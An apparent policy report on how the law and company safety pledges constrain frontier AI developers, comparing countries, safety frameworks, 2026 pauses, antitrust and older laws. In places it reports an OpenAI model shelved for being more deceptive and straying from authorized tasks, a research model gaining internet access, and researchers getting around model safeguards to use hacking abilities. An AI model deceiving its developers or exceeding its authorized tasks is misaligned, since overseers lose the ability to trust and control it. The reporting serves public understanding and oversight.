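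South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI in sensitive fields, the safety of "high-performance" AI, and transparency about generative AI, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The high-performance category, which is aimed at frontier models, starts at 10^26 training operations, the same figure as in California, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

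Article 32 requires the operator of such a system to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and to report to the Ministry of Science and ICT on how it has done this. The system's life includes the period before release, so the operator should have begun this work before releasing the system. But the operator does the work alone and doesn't need the ministry's permission to release a system.

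The act comes closest to a pre-release check in its rules on high-impact AI. Operators must "make efforts" to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they put the AI into a product. This requires them to attempt an assessment, not to complete one, and it applies to uses such as medical care more than to the underlying model.

The ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every 21 minutes. Fines apply only to three failures: not telling users about AI when the act requires it, not appointing a Korean representative, and disobeying one of the ministry's orders. A developer that neglected Article 32 by having no risk-management plan would therefore first be ordered to write one, and could be fined only if it disobeyed.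 Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation* describes this enforcement as light-touch.

For now the ministry is mostly not enforcing the act. It rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*), but it promised a grace period of at least a year. During that time it will generally postpone investigations and fines, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life, according to the US International Trade Administration. The grace period will last until at least January 2027, and officials have said they may extend it.

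The delay in investigations probably matters more than the delay in fines. A $20,000 fine would not change a large developer's plans, but an investigation might uncover something that embarrasses the company or interests a regulator in another country.

### Japan: guidance and the threat of publicity

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, a law mostly about encouraging AI, on May 28, 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*, the government wants Japan to be the world's "most AI-friendly country" and worries about low investment and slow adoption. Lawmakers deliberately left out strict rules that might discourage companies.

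Japan's AI act doesn't require developers to test, file or publish anything before they release a model. It also has no monetary penalties, according to White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law*. In December 2025 the government approved a national AI plan and guidelines on the proper development and use of AI.

The government's main tool is Article 16, which lets it give companies guidance and advice. The government may also publish information about a company that falls short, including its name, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. Bad publicity can hurt a company that sells to Japanese banks and ministries, but it gives a foreign developer with few Japanese customers much less reason to be careful. It also comes after the government has found a problem.

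### The United Kingdom: expert testers without legal powers

The British government promised a frontier AI bill but never introduced it. According to Tech Monitor, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in late 2024 that the bill would make the leading developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the government's testing institute more independence. The government's plans for 37 new bills, announced in the King's Speech in May 2026, did not include AI regulation, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

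The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is one of the best public testing bodies in the world. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) that the institute's work published in May 2026 found that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete had been doubling every five months since late 2024. Some evaluations need secret information about weapons or cyberattacks, so only a government can run them.

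The institute has no statutory right to closed models and gets them only because developers agree to share them. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release or disclosure of incidents. It also does not guarantee any action if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees, because the company decides what to do.

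The committee identified ten gaps, including no mandatory incident reporting, no power to halt a release, too few controls on internal use, and too few safeguards for open-weight models. It wants developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm, alongside more specific rules.

Ministers have defended the current system. One told the Commons in May that existing regulators already cover AI where people use it, and that new powers would let the government apply rules on illegal content to more chatbots (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). That answer is reasonable for chatbots, but it doesn't address a model that causes harm during testing, before anyone has used it. The institute itself had such an incident in July 2026.

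A better argument for the voluntary system is that the leading developers are American and Chinese, and might launch in Britain late or not at all if the institute could block their releases. They might also share less with the institute and argue with it more, whereas now they benefit from its expertise and have little to fear from sharing a model. Parliament could reduce these risks by giving a separate regulator the power to block releases and leaving the institute to test models. Foreign developers also seem willing to accept a good deal of regulation for access to the EU's market, though Britain's is much smaller.

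The UK government's position has shifted somewhat since the summer. In August Narayan declined to rule out a legal duty to test models before release (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). In September the government refused to support a backbench bill to ban superintelligent AI but said it was exploring narrower measures (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). In October it announced an AI security package that included plans for some changes to legislation (Muncaster, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, 2026). By early December the government had still not produced a frontier AI bill.

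### Does anyone besides China require a step before release?

| | Required before public release | Who checks | Who can stop it | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Security assessment and filing, for public services | The company, then the CAC | The CAC | Correction orders, suspension, or fines under other laws |
| South Korea | Risk management, but no approval | The company, which reports to the science ministry | The science ministry, after a violation | Up to 30 million won; mostly on hold in 2026 |
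| Japan | Nothing | Nobody routinely | Nobody, under the AI act | Possible public naming |
| United Kingdom | Nothing | The AI Security Institute, if the company agrees | Nobody, under any frontier AI law | Nothing |

South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom do not require developers to get official approval before releasing a model. The EU does not either, although its rules on catastrophic risk are stricter than China's.

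Chinese developers have worked under a form of pre-release approval since 2023 and have kept releasing strong models, which is useful evidence against the common objection that licensing would cripple an AI industry. They trail the leading American developers, but probably more because of US restrictions on advanced chips than because of the approval process. The evidence is limited because China's test, which involves asking a chatbot a few thousand questions, is much cheaper and quicker than finding out whether a model could help make a pathogen.

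China could also tighten its pre-release requirements fairly easily. In 2026 a major state-backed testing institution added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The Cyberspace Administration of China could require such tests before release by adding them to the standard that companies already have to meet for public services. Britain and Japan would have to pass a new law first.

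## How far do companies' voluntary safety commitments bind them?

Where the law requires little before a release, a company's own promises may be the only reason it tests a model or holds one back. Developers have made such promises to governments since 2023, and the leading companies have written detailed safety policies. They can change those policies whenever they like, and outsiders can check only part of what the companies do. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed models or training runs in 2026 when no law required them to.

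### What companies promised governments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test models for dangers before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and reward people who report flaws. The other four promises were to label AI-made audio and images, publish what models can and can't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer.

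The July version covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so it might never have applied to a company behind the leaders. The September version instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulation on the same subjects came into force. Nobody withdrew the commitments, so they outlasted Biden's executive order on AI.

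At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu AI of China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep its risk below that level. That promise goes further than anything in the American state laws, but each company sets the level for itself.

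On September 29, 2026, Trump published the newest set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its six signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, to try to keep their AI from hacking other systems, and to have a committee of each company's board review reports on its internal controls (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

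### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example of how they work:

1. OpenAI names the dangers it will track: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself.
2. It sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches "High" in biology, for instance, if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. "Critical" is for abilities that would open up entirely new ways to cause severe harm.
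3. It tests each new model to see whether it has reached a threshold.
4. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at Critical needs them during development as well.
5. A group of employees, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

If testers found that a new model could guide a biology student through most of the steps of making a known pathogen, OpenAI would classify the model as High and add safeguards, such as a filter that blocks these requests and a system for banning users who keep trying. The advisory group would judge whether these safeguards reduce the risk enough. If the group decided they did not, the chief executive could overrule it, and only the board could reverse that decision.

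Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the same basic design. It identifies levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the current version, credits Google with tightening security against insiders and well-resourced criminals, but finds the new governance section thin. It concludes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability.

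Anthropic's framework used to follow this design more strictly than the others. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies mainly on a published safety roadmap and regular "risk reports", in which the company argues that the danger from its models is acceptable. It provides for outside review of those reports and has a separate chapter of recommendations for the whole industry.

### How Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause

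Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic had to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, dropped that general promise but kept a narrower one, to delay if Anthropic both had a significant lead over its rivals and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

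Anthropic (2026) attributed the rewrite to what it had learned in more than two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. It mainly argued that some safeguards work only if the whole industry adopts them, and that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. Critics saw the change as a retreat. In a list reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin accused the company of abandoning its "unilateral commitments to slow or stop". Amodei replied for Anthropic that the company needed the flexibility.

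Anthropic's argument has some merit, because one company's pause does little good if a rival soon releases an equally dangerous model. But the same argument would have applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when pausing became expensive, and Anthropic dropped it as its models were becoming much more powerful. No regulator had to approve the change, and Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy by July 8.

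In April 2025, OpenAI similarly removed persuasion from the dangers its safety framework tracks, so mass manipulation no longer counted as a potential critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). A year later, OpenAI (2026) included harmful manipulation in a separate framework published for SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The law seems to have led the company to restore part of what it had removed.

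SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework binding, so a company can limit its duties by putting its firmest commitments in a separate voluntary policy. OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, which Calvin says is weaker than its main policy and contains nothing binding about internal use. If courts treat only the compliance framework as enforceable, the more ambitious promises will stay voluntary.

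A promise outside that document can still matter under other parts of the law. A company that advertises safeguards it doesn't have may be liable for deceiving customers. After an accident, an injured person's lawyer could cite the company's own policy or its competitors' policies as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

### Do companies keep their promises?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the most systematic study of the 2023 commitments, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two researchers agreed on 76 percent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

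The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), and Apple scored lowest with 13. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45. The later group had more than 15 months to publish something, so lack of time probably doesn't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories were already closer to doing what they promised. If so, the commitments may have changed their behavior less than the scores suggest.

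Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17 percent. Eleven scored zero and none scored above two-thirds, so the 22.9 percent average that the paper also gives is impossible. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because of their testing agreements with the federal AI institute.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a promise. The company may still have kept it. Companies have good reason to keep security measures secret, and only one of the eight commitments was about publishing anything. Other scores are too high. Companies scored best on labeling AI-made audio and images, at 92 percent, but half of them made no models that produce either and got the points automatically. The study therefore measures how well outsiders can check the promises more than how well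 companies keep them. For half the indicators, on average, outsiders couldn't confirm that a company had done what it said.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks independent experts to grade companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the best overall grade, a C+. None of the eight companies got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses humans. The experts grade each company against what they think it should do, which is often more than it promised.

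Both exercises rely largely on what companies disclose, but METR has seen more. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mostly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

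Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't test any models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it asked for only minor changes and removed nothing. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such an unflattering review to be published, but readers can't know about reviews that a company vetoes.

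METR had better access for its next assessment, which covered how far AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists that threshold among those changed since its previous report, in February. METR had also reviewed the February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk.

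Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's November assessment. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a sensible reason, and arguably a safety reason too, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's.

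A company can also fail to keep a promise without knowing it. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to filter out dangerous requests about chemistry and biology. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's analysis, points out that the company then revised its earlier estimate of that risk upward. Anyone who had read only the company's policy would have assumed that the classifier was working.

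### When companies held back in 2026

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that its upcoming Astra system might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking in the company's safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. The framework requires safeguards during development for a model at that level, so the pause was roughly what the framework called for. OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework, which it considered outdated.

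OpenAI paused again on September 20 after a research model gained limited internet access, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. The company wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

During that pause, news came out that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. Reuters cited a newspaper report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). This is probably the best evidence that a company's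 internal standards can stop the release of a finished product. The decision delayed OpenAI by perhaps a month, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the large first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and it will try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

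The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The effect is presumably small because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' training continue. The estimate doesn't include other possible benefits of the delay, such as time for security work that could prevent a model from being stolen or escaping.

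These decisions had drawbacks for the companies and are hard to reconcile with the view that voluntary safety policies are only public relations. Still, each company itself decided when to stop and when it was safe to start again. OpenAI's two pauses also followed problems with its own models, so they are weak evidence that a company would stop before anything had gone wrong.

### Why competition makes these promises fragile

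When a developer delays a model, it alone loses customers, and perhaps investors and staff, while everyone shares the benefit. That benefit mostly disappears if a competitor releases a similar model in the meantime. Each company might therefore prefer that all of them slow down, but have good reason not to do so on its own.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies both take competitors into account. Anthropic's has an appendix of commitments that relate to them. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports that since 2025, OpenAI's framework has let it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and make sure that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of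 severe harm.

Those conditions make it harder for a company to back out of a commitment quietly. But if several developers have such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for the rest. For example, one company might release a model without a safeguard, and a second might then drop the same safeguard because it no longer makes much difference. A third could then cite both examples.

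In the reply to Calvin that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei defends staying at the frontier as a way to reverse this process. He argues that a leading company can show that safe practices are commercially possible and so raise the standard for everyone, in a "race to the top". Some evidence supports this, since Anthropic's 2023 policy was the first and many developers now have one. But the strategy requires Anthropic to keep up with its competitors. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that the company was developing its AI twice as fast as a year earlier, while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

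### Could companies agree to slow down together?

A joint slowdown would spread the financial losses among companies, but it might be illegal. US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and an agreement to hold back better products closely resembles a cartel's agreement to limit supply. A safety motive may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding among its members, rejecting its argument that the ban protected public safety.

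In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI backed him. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

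The suit looks weak if it rests only on public statements, because the subscribers have to prove an actual agreement, and similar statements by several executives aren't enough. The law also generally protects companies that ask the government for regulation, even when competitors ask together. The threat of such suits could still do harm, because a cautious lawyer might advise a developer not to discuss release dates, or even dangerous test results, with a rival.

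Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. Altman is right about much of that work, since a company can improve its own security, delay its own model or publish a warning without anyone's agreement. A waiver matters mainly for companies' promises to wait if others do, which are the promises that would solve the competition problem.

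Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify that developers may share warnings and test results, though it probably couldn't protect an agreement on release dates. Congress could avoid the issue by requiring every developer to observe the same delay, because companies obeying a common rule aren't making an agreement with each other.

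## Which older, general laws reach model developers?

AI companies are subject to laws on copyright, privacy, consumer protection, online platforms and exports, most of which are older than foundation models. These laws have cost one developer $1.5 billion, stopped others from training on certain data, and in June 2026 took two of the world's most capable models offline. But each law covers a particular kind of wrong, such as pirating books or misleading customers, so a developer could comply with all of them and still build a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

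### Copyright: Anthropic's pirated books

Developers copy the works they train on, and US law forbids copying without permission unless it is "fair use". Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original.

In Bartz v. Anthropic, authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for using their books. According to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026), Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that developers may train on books they have bought but may not acquire pirated copies. Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books.

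US copyright law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the maximum for willful infringement. The final list in the case had 482,460 works, so damages could have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a second judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls the settlement the largest recovery ever in a copyright suit and reports a payment of about $3,127 per work, which authors usually have to split with their publishers. At least three appeals followed, two of them from law firms over fees.

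The settlement sets no precedent for other developers, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*. Judges also disagree about whether training on copyrighted books without permission is legal. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors had presented weak evidence. But he wrote that such training would often be illegal, since a model could flood the market with competing works. About 100 authors and publishers who left the Anthropic settlement have filed their own suits, which will give courts more chances to decide the question.

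Copyright law can make training data expensive, but it does little to limit what a model can do. A company that buys virology textbooks can train a model with the same dangerous knowledge as one that pirates them. Anthropic kept selling Claude throughout the copyright case against it.

### Data protection: Italy's case against OpenAI

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs people's privacy. The company must also tell people what it does with their data. Web text contains a lot of personal data, so the GDPR applies to training on it. The GDPR also applies to outputs, for example when a chatbot generates false information about a real person.

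Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. Within weeks, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people keep their data out of training and introduced age checks, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). In December 2024, the Garante announced a 15 million euro fine, mainly because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and had not been open enough with users. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) describes it as the first GDPR fine over generative AI. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign.

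The Court of Rome annulled both the fine and the campaign on March 18, 2026. It found that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI (PPC Land, 2026), but did not clear the company of the violations. The GDPR generally gives a company with an EU base a single lead authority, and OpenAI had opened an Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision. In March, the Garante said it could not consider an appeal until it saw the court's reasoning, which came out in May. At the time of the ruling, no other European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch.

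Ireland's data protection authority has achieved more without fining anyone. In June 2024 it got Meta to pause plans to train models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts in the EU. Meta resumed almost a year later, with clearer notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024 the authority went to court to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on EU users' posts, and X agreed to stop permanently.

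A privacy regulator can therefore stop some training before the model exists, which officials can't do under the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois. But it has to act on behalf of the people whose data is used. The impact assessment that the GDPR requires before high-risk uses of personal data also concerns those people's rights. If a developer trained a model to hack using mostly code and artificial exercises, the regulator would have few grounds to object, because that material contains little personal data.

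### Consumer protection: when a safety promise is deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and state attorneys general have similar powers under state law. These laws mostly affect developers from release onward, when they make claims to the public.

A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was harmed. Suppose a developer advertises that outside experts test every model before release, then skips the test for one model. Even if no law required the test, breaking the promise could be illegal, because customers could reasonably have chosen the product based on it.

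The law on deception gives voluntary commitments some legal force. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, argues that FTC scrutiny could turn companies' safety statements into evidence against them. Like California's SB 53, the law also gives companies a reason to promise less.

*Challenges for Foundation Model Liability and Regulatory Regimes* (2025), a chapter on US law, finds that developers are hard to hold responsible under many statutes, partly because the government must prove what the company knew or intended. Constitutional protection for speech may also cover some model output. Deception cases under the FTC Act, however, don't require proof of intent, and the Constitution gives false advertising little protection.

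The FTC began investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On October 14 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy and marketing. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and that the agency also planned to make executives testify. Such demands come before any lawsuit and may not lead to one.

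The same day, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety (Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026)). Texas also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company's chatbot often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). California's November suit is closer to frontier safety, because it also concerns how OpenAI tested dangerous models. These suits are all too recent to show what the courts will accept.

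In 2021 the photo app Everalbum settled FTC charges that it had misled users about face recognition and about deleting their photos. The settlement required it to delete the face recognition models it had developed with those photos. The FTC could seek a similar order against a developer that obtained its training data by deception. However, it generally can't fine a company for a first deception, only for violating an order issued afterward.

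### Platform law: X and Grok

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess "systemic risks" every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. They must also take reasonable measures against these risks.

In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok on X to undress real people, including children, in photos. On January 26, 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. The Commission said it would also check whether X had submitted the required assessment before the launch (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

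Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a low risk. Vergnolle cites a count of at least 23,000 such images that Grok generated. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

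The Commission still hadn't decided the case more than ten months after opening it. According to The Paypers, it can impose interim measures during an investigation and a fine afterwards. It had already fined X 120 million euros in December 2025 for other breaches, after a two-year investigation. X is challenging that fine in court, and the US Justice Department has applied to support the challenge (Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

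Of these laws, the DSA comes closest to a frontier safety law. It requires companies to look for risks before a launch, including foreseeable effects on public security and public health. A popular chatbot that helped people make a toxin would plausibly count as such a risk. The DSA will soon matter more to model developers because the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (Slaughter and May, 2026).

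But these duties apply to services with many users in Europe. They probably don't cover a model that a company sells only to other businesses through a programming interface, and they don't cover one that engineers are still training or testing.

### Export controls: chips, weights and a sudden recall

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts exports of the advanced chips that developers need for training. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and what for.

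The current rule on chips took effect on November 19, 2026. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power from data centers abroad that used American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires exporters to get a license if they know that a data center anywhere will supply a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. They also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for a company with a US headquarters or parent.

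Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a large amount at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. At half their peak speed, those chips would take about three years to complete a training run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so the rule covers data centers much smaller than those that train frontier models.

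These controls affect who can train a powerful model but not how carefully they do it. An American developer can use any number of chips in the United States without a license or a safety test.

Model weights are no longer on the export control list. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* describes a January 2025 Biden administration rule that required a license to export the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The government never enforced that rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it.

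Even without that rule, the Commerce Department used export law in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Its June 12 letter required a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Another company had reportedly told officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards and could use the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

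Two weeks later Commerce let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). On June 30 it lifted the restrictions on both models, after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included looking for and addressing security risks (DW).

The letter worked much like a product recall, but its legal basis was doubtful. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order covered all foreigners. It also isn't clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Mayer Brown notes that BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers think it lacks that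 power now.

Commerce could argue that access to a model is an export because a foreign rival can use it to copy the model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument strained. Export rules on foreigners inside the United States don't cover the compiled form of a program, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce would have a stronger case over the weights themselves, since anyone with the weights and the model's design has the working model.

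On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued to overturn the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Commerce lifted the order a week later, so the courts may never decide whether it was legal.

The process was also unusually closed. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that no other agency had reviewed the order or was required to (S&P Global (2026)). *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026) argues that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option but to issue private, one-off orders like this one, which leave the public and other developers unsure what the threat is.

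### Does existing law already cover AI?

| Law | Must developers look for catastrophic risks? | Can an authority stop a model or a training run? |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | No | A court can, to prevent infringement |
| Data protection | No, only risks to people from the use of their data | Yes, if the company uses personal data unlawfully |
| Consumer protection | No | A court order or settlement can, after an unfair or deceptive practice |
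| Platform law | Partly, for services with at least 45 million EU users | The Commission can restrict a feature on a very large service |
| Export controls | No | Commerce can block transfers to foreigners; its power over remote use is disputed |

Computer-crime law and private suits for injury apply to developers too, but neither requires them to test a model before release.

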